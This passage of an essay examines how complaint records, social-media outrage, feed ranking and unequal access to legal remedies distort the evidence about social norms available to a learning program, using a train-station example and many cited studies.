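In the invented example, at least 98% of the occasions for each norm produce no complaint, but not always because people complied. People comply with the norm against hitting the staff on all but one of the 9,991 occasions without a complaint. For the norm about bags, 2,940 of the 9,940 occasions without a complaint, or about 30%, are breaches that nobody reported.

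Suppose a station received no complaints about queue-jumping for a month. Perhaps nobody pushed in, which would be some evidence of a norm, though the queues may have been too short to make pushing in worthwhile. Or perhaps people did push in and the others did not mind. That would be evidence against the norm, or at least for an exception to it, such as one for people whose trains were about to leave.

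The other explanations reveal little about the norm. Everyone may have been looking at their phones when the intruder slipped in, though lack of witnesses matters more for fare-dodging, which people try to hide. Travellers may have noticed and minded but been afraid of a fight, or they may have given up complaining because the company had done nothing about their earlier complaints.

People also tend to be lenient with those close to them. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, texted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada at five random times a day for three days, asking whether they had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues (2018), in *Moral punishment in everyday life*, later analysed 1,360 reports of immoral acts by other people. Among acts they considered equally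 wrong, participants wanted to punish friends and partners less than average, strangers more than average, and close family members about as much as average.

The researchers measured people's wish to punish, not whether they complained. But if people act on that wish, their silence about a friend's conduct is poor evidence that they find it acceptable.

Participants had also only heard about most of the 1,360 acts (64.6%), for example through gossip or the media. They had witnessed 23.3% and suffered 12.1%. After allowing for how wrong the acts seemed, participants wanted to punish acts they had heard about more than acts they had witnessed (2.92 versus 2.47 on a scale from 0 to 6). If complaints follow the same pattern, eyewitnesses will complain less often than people who only heard about the act.

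### What blame alone cannot separate

An act may draw no blame because it is merely permitted, because it is required, or because it is supererogatory, meaning that it goes beyond what anyone expects. A learner can tell these apart only if it also sees praise, or how people react when somebody fails to act.

| Act at the station | Blame for doing it | Blame for not doing it | Praise for doing it |
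|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing into the queue (forbidden) | Yes | No | No |
| Reading a newspaper in the queue (permitted) | No | No | No |
| Calling for help when a passenger collapses (required) | No | Yes, but people seldom fail to | Sometimes |
| Giving up your place to someone about to miss a train (admirable) | No | No | Yes |

Without the last column, reading a newspaper and giving up your place look identical. If nobody at the station has ever ignored a collapsed passenger, calling for help looks the same too. A program trained on this record would avoid pushing in, but it would have no reason to prefer calling for help in an emergency to reading a newspaper.

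Complaints about failures to act can identify some duties, but they can also mislead. A woman who missed her train may complain that nobody let her go first. The program cannot infer from her complaint whether the others had a duty to let her or she was just disappointed that nobody was generous.

Recording when people do not object would not solve this problem. The public log in the simulation by Vinitsky and colleagues includes every time an agent held back from punishing, but it records the same zero for an act nobody minds and an act everybody admires. A learner needs evidence of gratitude or praise to tell them apart.

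*Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), a text-message study, suggests that people are less likely to hear about good deeds than bad ones when they were not there. Of the 13,240 responses, 29% included a moral or immoral act, and the two kinds were about equally common. Participants reported committing about three times as many moral acts as immoral ones, but among acts they had only heard about, immoral ones outnumbered moral ones by about 2.5 to one.

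Participants may have overstated how well they behaved. But Koleva points out in *Some good news about everyday moral life* that they also reported being the target of more moral acts than immoral ones, and they had less reason to exaggerate those. So good deeds probably were more common in participants' direct dealings with others and rarer in what they heard. A program trained on text learns only from what people chose to pass on.

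The study is a better measure of the admirable acts missing from a record of violations than of the missing compliance. Its examples of moral acts include helping a lost tourist and giving a sandwich to a homeless person. In the other 71% of responses, participants reported nothing of moral significance, although most had presumably spent the past hour not stealing, not hitting anyone and waiting their turn. People don't think to mention that they kept the rules, even when researchers ask about moral conduct.

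### What people infer from compliance

People can infer a norm from compliance without seeing anyone object. *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 32 young adults each. Participants watched a group of five cartoon characters, four of which could move while the fifth waited. Before and after seeing the others move, participants estimated the probability that the group had a norm of moving in a straight line. Their initial estimates were close to 50%.

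In the first experiment, between one and four characters moved in a straight line and the rest stood still. The more characters moved this way, the more confident participants became, and even one raised the average estimate above 50%. In the other two experiments, the characters that did not move in a straight line jumped instead. In the third, the average estimate was 32% when one of the four moved in a straight line, 57% when two did, 75% when three did and 85% when all four did.

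One character moving in a straight line therefore raised belief in the norm when the others stood still and lowered it when the others jumped. Belief depended on the share of characters that complied, not just the number. A file of complaints is like a version of the experiment that shows only the jumpers, so one jumper among four characters would look the same as one among four hundred.

The experiments are less informative about disapproval. Duan and colleagues argue that participants were inferring what group members ought to do, but none of the characters objected to jumping. Participants may have inferred only that the group had a habit, though they did distinguish the norm from personal preference. As the share moving in a straight line rose from a quarter to all, their estimate that the waiting character *wanted* to do the same rose only from 55% to 74%. Participants also knew that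 the task was about norms, whereas a program that reads complaints has to identify which conduct is relevant.

### How much a single breach can teach

A defender of learning from complaint can reply that one breach is often more informative than many cases of compliance. In Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian model, a scolding considered on its own raises the odds that a norm exists about as much as 16 travellers who quietly comply.

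Remarks about exceptions can also reveal the rule. Gordon and Van Durme suggest having programs learn from sentences such as "The tree had no branches", which nobody would write unless trees usually had them. People write "was late" so often because they expect one another to be on time, and a program designed to account for this would treat the 15-to-1 ratio as evidence that punctuality is normal. A complaint that a man "didn't even wait his turn" states what he should have done, so a program might need only one of the nine complaints about hitting the staff to learn that people object to it.

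This reply works well for finding out that a norm exists. It does less to show how strong the norm is, and it does not help with norms that nobody breaks.

Breaches can also help locate the boundary of a rule. Suppose travellers may hold their place in a queue with a bag while they buy coffee, and a program has to learn how long they may stay away. If a thousand people leave for two minutes and nobody objects, the program learns that two minutes is acceptable, but the last few hundred cases add almost nothing. A single complaint about someone who left for ten minutes shows that the limit is probably below ten.

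Adding complaints about absences of 15 and 30 minutes would not narrow the range further. The limit could still be nine minutes, or people could object to any absence at all. The most useful extra case would be a traveller who left for eight minutes without anyone minding, but that case would not appear in a record of complaints.

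## How much does social media distort the record of outrage?

When a passenger complains to a railway company, a clerk reads the letter and files it. If the woman from the ticket queue posts about the man who pushed in, other users can like her post, share it or ignore it. The platform's software determines how many people see the post, and its readers have to guess how angry she was.

These steps can distort which acts appear in the record, because people write more about whatever earned them attention before, and audiences spread some posts much further than others. They can also distort how intense the disapproval seems. A program might therefore conclude that people object to queue-jumping more often than to worse offences, or that people who find it mildly annoying are furious about it.

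Nearly all the research concerns Twitter, which changed its name to X in July 2023.

### What likes teach people to write

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, asked whether people express more outrage after others reward them for it. To find outrage in millions of tweets, they trained a program, the Digital Outrage Classifier, on 26,000 tweets labelled by hand. These tweets came from five American controversies, including Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court and United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked plane. Labellers counted a tweet as outrage if its author seemed to feel emotions such as anger, disgust or contempt in response to a breach of their own morals, and to blame someone or want to punish them.

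They then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, about half of whom had tweeted about Kavanaugh and half about United. They compared each user's outrage on a given day with the likes and shares their outrage had received the day before. They allowed for how much each user tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed that week and how well their other tweets had done. When the feedback on a user's outrage doubled, their outrage the next day rose by 2% to 3%.

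This effect is small. If each doubling of feedback added the same amount, ten times the usual feedback would predict an increase of only 7% to 10%. Brady and colleagues argue that small effects can add up over time, but the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. They may have formed their habits early, in which case the daily figure understates how much likes had already changed them. The weaker effect also suggests, however, that the growth levels off.

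Users whose contacts had more extreme political views also expressed more outrage, after allowing for the users' own views. They may have copied their contacts, or people who express more outrage may choose contacts with more extreme views.

Brady and colleagues ran two experiments, with 120 people each, to separate these explanations. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an unfamiliar network, of which either nine or none expressed outrage. They then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral political tweet to post, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. On the first choice, before anyone had received a like, those who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by about five to one, while those who had seen the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by a little under two to one.

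In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups came to choose them more often. In the second, the group that had seen a neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post more of them. So people learn to post whatever their audience rewards, whether or not it is outrage. The experiments can't show how strongly this happens in ordinary life, since the participants were trying to earn likes and picked from tweets that other people had written.

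A program that learns from complaints may mistake a difference between audiences for a difference between norms. Suppose travellers in two cities mind queue-jumping equally, but people get likes for posting about it in only one of them. That city will produce more complaints, and the program may infer that the norm against queue-jumping is stronger there.

### Which posts people pass on

After someone posts a complaint, other people decide whether to share it. In 2017, William Brady and others reported that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet increased retweets by about 20%, an effect they called *moral contagion*. Moral-emotional words, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion", carry both a moral and an emotional meaning. Because the count includes words like "compassion", it doesn't measure only disapproval.

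Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the result in the original data, then tested six other collections of tweets on subjects such as COVID-19, the #MeToo movement and the Brexit referendum. Before they controlled for other influences, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six. When they added the original study's controls, such as the number of followers, the effect in the COVID-19 tweets fell from 15% to a negligible 1%. It stayed at about 27% in tweets about the Mueller report, the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The other four collections lacked the information needed for the same controls, so the tests on them were not exact replications.

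Burton and colleagues also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. In five of the six collections, this count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did, although there is no plausible reason why these letters would make people share a tweet. A large collection of tweets can therefore easily produce a statistically significant pattern that means nothing. Moral contagion may still be real, but a correlation from any single collection is weak evidence for it.

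Four years later, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) answered with much more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They preregistered their plans, repeated the original analysis on 849,266 messages and found an increase of 15% per word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12% (95% confidence interval: 6% to 19%). They found the effect again when they used the language model GPT-3.5 instead of the word list to rate the messages.

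This largely settles that the pattern is real, though at a little over half its original size. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since moral-emotional words may be common in tweets that people would have shared anyway. Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, report experiments in which such wording affected what people said they would share, but these measured intentions rather than actual sharing.

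If each moral-emotional word increases shares by 12%, a complaint with three more of these words than another would get about 40% more shares. This difference could greatly affect a program that learns from popular posts but hardly affect one that reads every post once.

*Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures* (Schöne, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) also found a difference between what people write and what they share. The study compared about 428,000 tweets by public figures with as many by ordinary users, all from January 2019. Both groups wrote more positive tweets than negative ones, and public figures wrote slightly fewer negative tweets than ordinary users. But more negative tweets tended to get more retweets, especially when public figures wrote them, and above all politicians. Weighting a sample of tweets by retweets would therefore make it look much gloomier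 and give more weight to politicians' complaints. The study measured negative wording in general, which includes sadness and fear as well as outrage.

### When people share a cause without supporting it

A program might treat each share of a complaint as one more person who disapproves. Petitions offer a way to check this, because people can share a petition, sign it, or both. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 Change.org petitions. According to PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, the posts were in English and dated from 2006 to 2023, and the researchers used the Digital Outrage Classifier to find those that expressed outrage.

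Outraged posts got more likes and reposts, but outrage was linked to more signatures only indirectly, through wider sharing. Wording that stressed taking action, belonging to a group or helping others was linked to more signatures but not to more sharing. Counting shares would therefore overrate causes that people promote with outrage relative to those they promote in other ways.

Leach and colleagues also found that among posts that had spread equally far, the outraged ones were associated with fewer signatures. This could happen even if outrage put nobody off signing. A post can spread because it is outraged or because many people support its cause. If two posts spread equally far and one relied on outrage to do so, its cause is probably less popular, so it would attract fewer signatures.

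Signatures also measure disapproval imperfectly, since people who disapprove of something may not sign a petition because they dislike its demand or expect it to fail. But signing takes slightly more effort than reposting and commits the signer to a particular demand, so it is probably the better sign of support.

### What the feed puts first

Most users see posts ranked by software that predicts which ones they will engage with and puts those near the top. In April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A reply counts as engagement whether or not it agrees with the post, so an unfair complaint could rise in the ranking because many people object to it.

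Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the effects of this ranking. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order without being told which list each came from.

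Tweets from the ranked list expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, or about half the usual spread in the ratings. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Sadness and anxiety also rose, but only about half as much as anger. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues got broadly similar results when they had GPT-4 rate the tweets instead.

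Users valued the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. A program that treated engagement as endorsement would therefore be wrong about political posts in particular.

Letting users choose what they see would not have produced a neutral record either. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by how much the person said they wanted to see them. The result was less angry and had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to re-sort, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better.

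A later audit suggests that the problem continued after Twitter changed owners and became X. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, set up 1,120 accounts on X and had GPT-4o operate them in the weeks after the November 2024 US election. Each account acted as one of 14 fictional Americans and browsed both the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed.

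In the chronological feed, 3.9% of posts were toxic, meaning abusive or hateful, and 14.0% were polarising, meaning that they set social groups against each other in moral terms, for instance by blaming one of them. Of the two measures, polarisation is closer to moral outrage. The ranked feed had 39% more toxic posts and 32% more polarising ones. These relative increases are large, but toxic posts still made up only about one in 18 posts, compared with one in 26 in the chronological feed, and most posts shown to the accounts were neither toxic nor polarising.

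The increase also depended on the account's political leaning. Toxic posts rose by 80% for left-leaning accounts but did not rise significantly for right-leaning ones, so a program could not correct for the exaggeration by dividing by a single factor. Morosini and colleagues' accounts were all new, and GPT-4o was instructed to like, follow or open replies at least once in every five posts, so the ranking may treat established human users differently.

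Ranking also affects whose complaints people see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023, some of whom installed software that recorded their feeds. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% of those in the ranked feed, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Activists have more reason than journalists to choose incidents that help a cause, so the ranked feed probably changes which offences people see, even where it doesn't change the tone.

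However, the ranked feed did not make participants like their political opponents any less over the seven weeks. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, also found no effect on polarisation. An angrier feed therefore does not show that its readers have become equally angry.

The accounts a user follows may affect what they see more than the ranking does. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) reports on an audit during the 2022 US midterm elections. Ranking changed the political slant of what users saw, but much less than the slant differed between left-leaning and right-leaning networks. A program that collected a chronological feed to avoid the ranking would still get posts from only one network. Ranking also influences that feed over time,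 because people tend to follow accounts that the software has shown them.

A researcher could collect every public post instead of relying on feeds. This would remove the direct effect of ranking but not the indirect one, because ranking also affects what people see and therefore what they complain about. If the software shows a video of a queue-jumper to a million people, thousands of them may post genuine complaints about him.

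### A few people can write most of the complaints

Even a complete set of posts would over-represent the people who post most. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research showing that a politically extreme minority writes most of the political content that users see. That claim covers political posts in general, so it does not establish how few people write the hostile ones.

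The accounts whose posts spread furthest are also few. Schöne and colleagues report that before November 2022, when Twitter began selling verification to anyone, only about 420,000 of its 229 million active users (0.18%) had verified accounts. Yet these users were central to how content spread.

A small group can easily distort a count of complaints. If 20 out of 1,000 travellers post every day about people eating on trains, they add 600 complaints to the record in a month. The other 980 may not care, but a program that counts posts rather than people would find a strong norm against eating on trains.

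### Readers see more outrage than writers report

People who write the angriest posts may be less angry than they sound. To find out, Brady and colleagues used their classifier in 2020 to spot outraged and calmer tweets about American politics as people posted them. They messaged the writers within 15 minutes and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how outraged and happy they had felt while writing. Other people, all Democrats or Republicans, then read the tweets and estimated the writers' feelings on the same scale.

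In the first study, 110 readers rated the outrage of 133 tweet authors 0.59 points higher than the authors rated it themselves. The gap was 0.58 points in a second study with 200 authors and 190 readers, and 0.62 when another 350 readers judged the same tweets. Readers did not overestimate happiness. Those who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

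Brady and colleagues could not fully determine whether readers had misread the tweets or writers had exaggerated their anger, as people sometimes do to impress their own side. Writers might also have played down their outrage when a university research team asked about it. In the first two cases, a program that takes the tweets at face value will overestimate how much people mind.

Further experiments tested how people judge a network's outrage after reading many such tweets together. Six hundred participants each saw one of two feeds, whose authors had reported equal outrage on average. Earlier readers had greatly overestimated the outrage in the first feed's tweets and had judged the second feed's more accurately. Participants rated the outrage of the whole network at 5.82 for the first feed and 3.53 for the second. Most of that gap was to be expected, because Brady and colleagues had chosen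 the first feed's tweets for sounding angrier than their authors felt. But 5.82 is also higher than 5.30, the average that readers had given the same tweets one at a time. People seem to give the most furious tweets extra weight when they judge a group.

In a similar experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the first feed also thought it more appropriate to post outraged tweets in that network. Misjudging how others feel could therefore change how people write and add more outrage to the record.

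Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the three studies of authors and readers. After correcting the error, he reproduced all the reported effects.

Programs that detect outrage are likely to have the same problem as readers, because researchers usually train them on readers' judgements. The Digital Outrage Classifier predicts whether a person labelling a tweet would see outrage in it, and its developers had no measure of what the people tweeting felt. The anger ratings in Milli and colleagues' audit also came from readers. But if readers overestimated anger equally in both lists, the difference between them would still be right.

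### How much each distortion could matter

An invented example gives a rough idea of the combined effect on intensity. Suppose 100 people post about the queue-jumper. On a seven-point scale, 90 of them feel outrage of 2 and ten feel 6, so the average is 2.4. If each furious post has three more moral-emotional words and therefore gets 40% more shares, the average across all the shares is about 2.5. A ranked feed that raised anger by 0.47 standard deviations would add roughly 0.6 points, and readers' overestimates would add another 0.6, so the average would seem to be about 3.7.

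These effects come from different studies with different measures, and they may overlap, so their total is only a rough estimate. But it suggests that social media distorts the intensity of outrage moderately. Mild annoyance would look like anger, but not fury, and a post's wording would contribute much less to the distortion than how posts are ranked or how readers interpret them.

The distortion of which acts appear could be far larger, because attention is so uneven. In the ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, a quarter of the posts had at most 174 likes and another quarter had at least 8,197. A program that weighted posts by likes would count a post with 8,197 likes 47 times as heavily as one with 174. Those posts covered every subject, not just complaints, but if likes on complaints vary even half as much, they could easily determine which offences seem to matter most.

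Uneven attention can make the record more accurate. In the earlier example of three norms at a station, people filed 60 complaints about bags on seats, 200 about queue-jumping and nine about hitting the staff. If people shared each of these complaints once, twice and 100 times respectively, the total shares would be 60, 400 and 900, which ranks the norms correctly by seriousness. Sharing can make up for the rarity of serious breaches when people share a complaint because the act was serious. It misleads when they share it because the offender was famous or belonged to the opposing political party, and the reason cannot be determined from a count of shares.

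### Beyond American politics on Twitter

The evidence comes mostly from disputes in which one political camp was angry at another. Queue-jumping isn't a partisan issue, so people may have less to gain by expressing outrage about it. Milli and colleagues found a larger increase in anger among political tweets than among tweets in general, which suggests that ranking distorts everyday complaints less than political ones. Brady and colleagues caution that their findings on readers may not extend to less political topics or to other platforms.

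Some evidence comes from other countries. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) mentions a study in which Twitter found that its own ranking favoured the mainstream political right over the left in six of seven countries. But that study concerned political slant rather than outrage. Platforms also change their software without notice, so a correction based on Twitter in 2023 could be wrong for X today. It would also have no clear application to a forum such as AITA, where readers vote comments up or down.

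These studies compare one feed with another, or readers with writers. A more basic gap is that none compares the norms a program would learn from the posts with what people in the same population actually disapprove of. Researchers could make this comparison by training one program on a ranked feed and another on a chronological feed from the same users, then checking both against a survey of those users. If the two programs gave different estimates of how angry people were but ranked the offences in the same order, the distortion would matter much less for a program meant only to learn what people disapprove of.

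## Whose grievances reach the record?

Most people who feel wronged never post about it, write to an authority or go to court. Before people file a complaint, they have to notice a harm, decide that somebody is to blame and conclude that objecting is worth the trouble. Sociologists of law began to study these steps closely around 1980, partly to find out why so few conflicts end up in court. Their work also helps to predict whose objections would appear in the records a program learns from.

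### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide the process into three steps. *Naming* is recognising that an experience has been harmful. *Blaming* is holding another person or organisation responsible, which turns the harm into a grievance. *Claiming* is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. A claim becomes a dispute if the other side rejects it, even in part. A claim is narrower than a complaint. The woman who posts about the queue-jumper is complaining, but she isn't making a claim, because she doesn't ask him for anything.

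Their main example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They began to seek compensation only once they saw their condition as a problem and held their employers or the manufacturers responsible. A program that read the shipyards' complaint files from the earlier years would have found little evidence that the workers objected to their condition.

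Felstiner and colleagues argue that most potential disputes disappear at these early stages, and that social position affects who drops out. People who blame themselves for a harm are less likely to voice a grievance, and some learn only from others that they could object. After a woman said on Chicago television that she had won damages for being strip-searched during a routine traffic stop, hundreds of women phoned the station with similar stories. A program that counted complaints would have registered a sudden change in what people objected to, when the main change was probably in who felt able to complain.

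Small differences at each step compound. Suppose two groups each suffer 1,000 harms, and a harm has to pass four steps to enter the record: naming, blaming, claiming and filing a case. If 60% of the first group's harms pass each step and 40% of the second group's do, the first group files 130 cases and the second 26. If a reform then makes filing so easy that everyone who makes a claim also files a case, the totals rise to 216 and 64. The second group's share improves, but the gap between the groups grows from 104 cases to 152. This is why Felstiner and colleagues suspect that easier access to courts can benefit mainly people who were already likely to complain.

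The steps are less orderly in practice. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite this framework, describes it as linear and emphasises the audiences that become involved before a dispute reaches the law. Friends, union officials and lawyers can all change what a person thinks the problem is. Felstiner and colleagues give an example from mediator training in which a wife hits her husband's lover with a rock. The police and the court deal only with the attack, although the women's dispute is about the man. A program that read only the court file would learn nothing about how either woman thinks a husband should behave.

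### How few grievances become court cases

Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, used a telephone survey of 5,147 households in five American court districts to estimate how many grievances drop out. In January 1980, interviewers asked whether anyone in the household had experienced any of 33 kinds of problem in the past three years. Most problems counted only if at least $1,000 was at stake, roughly $4,000 today. About 42% of households reported at least one. For problems that had ended by the interview, Miller and Sarat calculated how many of every 1,000 grievances reached each later stage.

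| Stage reached, per 1,000 grievances | All types | Injury or damage | Discrimination | After a divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Dispute | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Lawyer involved | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filing | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

People usually complained to the other party when the stakes were high, but only one grievance in 20 reached a court. Many of the others would have left no public trace, because a tenant can argue with a landlord over a repair without involving anyone else.

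Injury claims seldom became disputes because insurers paid most of them routinely. Miller's *Erratum for "Grievances, Claims, and Disputes"* corrects a programming error that had swapped full and partial payment for these claims. In the corrected data, about 85% of the claimants received everything they asked for.

Discrimination was the main exception. Seven in ten people with a discrimination grievance made no claim, though 26.6% complained without asking for anything. Miller and Sarat suggest that someone refused a job may find looking for another more urgent than making a claim, and that people who assert themselves risk a reputation as troublemakers even if they win. Of those who made a claim, 58% got nothing.

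These differences could badly mislead a program that learned from court filings. About 14% of households reported discrimination, and about 2.6% reported a problem following a divorce, such as a dispute over child support. Yet at the rates in the table, the divorce problems would produce about ten times as many filings. This is weak evidence of which conduct people mind more, because changes to alimony or visiting arrangements often require a court, whereas a person refused a job can apply elsewhere.

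The survey also misses people who never came to have a grievance. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* points out that no survey of this kind can record injuries that people did not perceive, and that people may forget disputes they chose to avoid. Miller and Sarat found that households that had used a lawyer were about 11 percentage points more likely to report a grievance, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. Contact with lawyers may teach people to see a bad experience as somebody's fault, or people with more grievances may hire more lawyers. The survey also left out small grievances, which people are presumably even less likely to take to an authority.

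### Does the law favour complaints from above?

The sociologist Donald Black proposed a general account of who turns to the law in *The Behavior of Law* (1976). He defined law as "governmental social control", which includes a call to the police as well as a trial, and treated it as a quantity that can be larger or smaller. Several of his claims bear on who complains to the authorities:

- People of higher rank use more law than people of lower rank.
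- An offence by someone of low rank against someone of high rank attracts the most law. Next come offences between people of high rank, then those between people of low rank, and finally those by the high against the low. Myers (1980), in *Predicting the Behavior of Law*, sets out this order.
- People use more law against strangers than against family and friends, and less again where the parties' lives hardly touch.
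- People use more law where other kinds of control, such as families, churches and neighbours, are weak.

If Black is right, official records would contain many complaints by managers about cleaners and few by cleaners about managers. A program could then learn in detail what cleaners owe managers but very little about what managers owe cleaners.

The evidence for Black's predictions is mixed. *Crime Victims’ Decisions to Call the Police* (Xie and Baumer, 2019) reviews decades of research, much of it based on surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered. Older victims are more likely to call the police, as Black predicted. But studies often find higher reporting rates for crimes against women and against African Americans, which contradicts him. Several American studies using data from the 1970s and early 1980s found that victims reported rapes by strangers more often than rapes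 by people they knew, but many later studies found no such difference. Some researchers attribute this shift to changes in attitudes and in rape law.

In many of these studies, the seriousness of the crime was the best predictor of whether someone called the police. This is encouraging for learning norms from complaints, since it suggests that people decide whether to report an act based at least partly on how bad it was.

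Black's theory did no better with neighbourhood nuisances. In *Mobilizing Law in Response to Collective Problems*, Doyle and Luckenbill (1991) used a 1979 telephone survey of 3,310 residents of eight Chicago neighbourhoods, covering ten problems that included barking dogs, litter, drug use and neglectful landlords. Residents who called something a big problem said whether they had contacted the police or another official about it. Race and income made virtually no difference. Doyle and Luckenbill write that men were more likely to contact officials about landlords and about people who insulted passers-by, as Black would predict. But they coded men as 0 and women as 1, so their positive coefficients imply that women were more likely to do so.

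This test had little power to detect modest differences, because each analysis covered only 112 to 334 people. It also began after everyone in it had decided that the problem was a big one, so it would miss any effect of status on naming.

Greenberg (1983), in *Donald Black's Sociology of Law*, objects that Black lists relationships between law and other variables without deriving them from any account of why people act as they do, so his theory gives no reason to expect a relationship to hold in a new setting. *Resistance to Innovation in the Sociology of Law*, a reply to Greenberg, defends Black for treating legal rules as something to explain instead of using them to explain behaviour. Greenberg's objection matters more for designing a learner, because a designer who wanted to give extra weight to complaints from low-status people would need to know how much less often they complain in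 the learner's setting, and that can't be worked out from Black's propositions.

### Officials as a last resort

Black also predicted that people who dealt with a problem informally would make less use of the law, but this prediction failed more clearly. In Chicago, people who had got together with their neighbours about a problem were more likely to contact officials about it, for all ten problems. Their odds were between about two and 19 times those of other residents.

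Doyle and Luckenbill explain this with the work of the sociologists Robert Emerson and Sheldon Messinger, who published *The Micro-Politics of Trouble* in 1977. In their account, trouble often starts as a vague sense that something is wrong. The person affected first tries to influence the troublemaker directly. If that fails, they bring in friends or relatives, and only then turn to officials. The trouble becomes more definite as this happens, because each person involved has to decide what kind of problem it is and who is causing it. The Chicago survey did not record which step came first, so it can't confirm this sequence. Some residents may just have been more inclined to try everything.

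People can also respond to a grievance without objecting directly. *Responding to Roommate Troubles* describes some people who manage a roommate's annoying behaviour without confrontation, some who complain to the roommate, and some who give up on the relationship and become distant or openly hostile. Suppose one student washes a roommate's dishes every night for a year, another asks once and gets results, and a third writes to the housing office. All three may hold the same norm about dishes, but only the third leaves a record.

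The official record therefore over-represents conflicts in which informal remedies failed or were never available. A landlord who can threaten not to renew a lease may never need to report a noisy tenant, but a tenant with a noisy landlord has no such threat to make. Here the less powerful party would complain to officials more often, which is the opposite of what Black's theory predicts. This may be one reason the evidence on status is mixed.

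Whether a grievance reaches a particular record also depends on whom the victim tells. Xie and Baumer report that among 956 women in New Zealand who had experienced violence from a partner, 13% had contacted the police, 45% had told only family or friends, and 23% had told nobody. People in schools and workplaces often report crimes to a teacher or an employer instead of the police. In California, police files and employers' reports of assaults at work overlapped very little, so a program that read only one set would have missed most of the assaults in the other.

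### What complaining costs

People may also stay silent because they expect to suffer for complaining. The feminist scholar Sara Ahmed resigned from Goldsmiths, University of London, in 2016 in protest at its handling of sexual harassment. For *Complaint!* (2021), which analyses how institutions stop complaints, she interviewed forty students, academics, researchers and administrators. Some had made formal complaints, mostly about harassment or bullying at universities, and others had considered complaining but decided against it.

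In the Xtra Magazine interview *Sara Ahmed says we need more complainers, not less*, Ahmed says that people often keep quiet because others tell them a complaint would damage the organisation, their careers or their lives. According to the description of her later book, *No is Not a Lonely Utterance*, complaining to an institution can leave people isolated while the original injustice remains unresolved. Complainants also spend time on forms and meetings, and have to describe what happened to them repeatedly.

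Complaining is riskier for some people than for others. A doctoral student who depends on a supervisor for a reference risks more by complaining about him than a tenured colleague does. If he bullies students and professors equally, the professors may still write most of the complaints, and a program trained on those complaints might rate bullying a professor as worse than bullying a student.

A department may receive no complaints of harassment because its members saw what happened to the last person who complained. Universities also keep most such complaints confidential, so even a formal complaint may never appear in any text that a program could read.

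Ahmed's interviews show how institutions can discourage complaints, but not how often they do. She sought out people with experience of the complaint process, and those whose complaints went smoothly had less reason to take part.

### The same problem in different streets

Calling the city about a noisy neighbour is far less risky than accusing a supervisor. Many American cities have a phone line for such complaints, usually 311, and these lines produce enough records to compare one street with another.

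In *Contested Boundaries* (2016), the sociologists Joscha Legewie and Merlin Schaeffer analysed 4.7 million requests to New York's 311 service, each with a time and a location. They used edge-detection algorithms, which normally find the outlines of objects in images, to locate the borders between areas where different ethnic and racial groups lived. Complaints about neighbours who made noise, drank in public or blocked a driveway were more frequent where one group's area gradually gave way to another's than where the border was sharp. Legewie and Schaeffer argue that these in-between areas are contested in a way that clearly divided ones are not.

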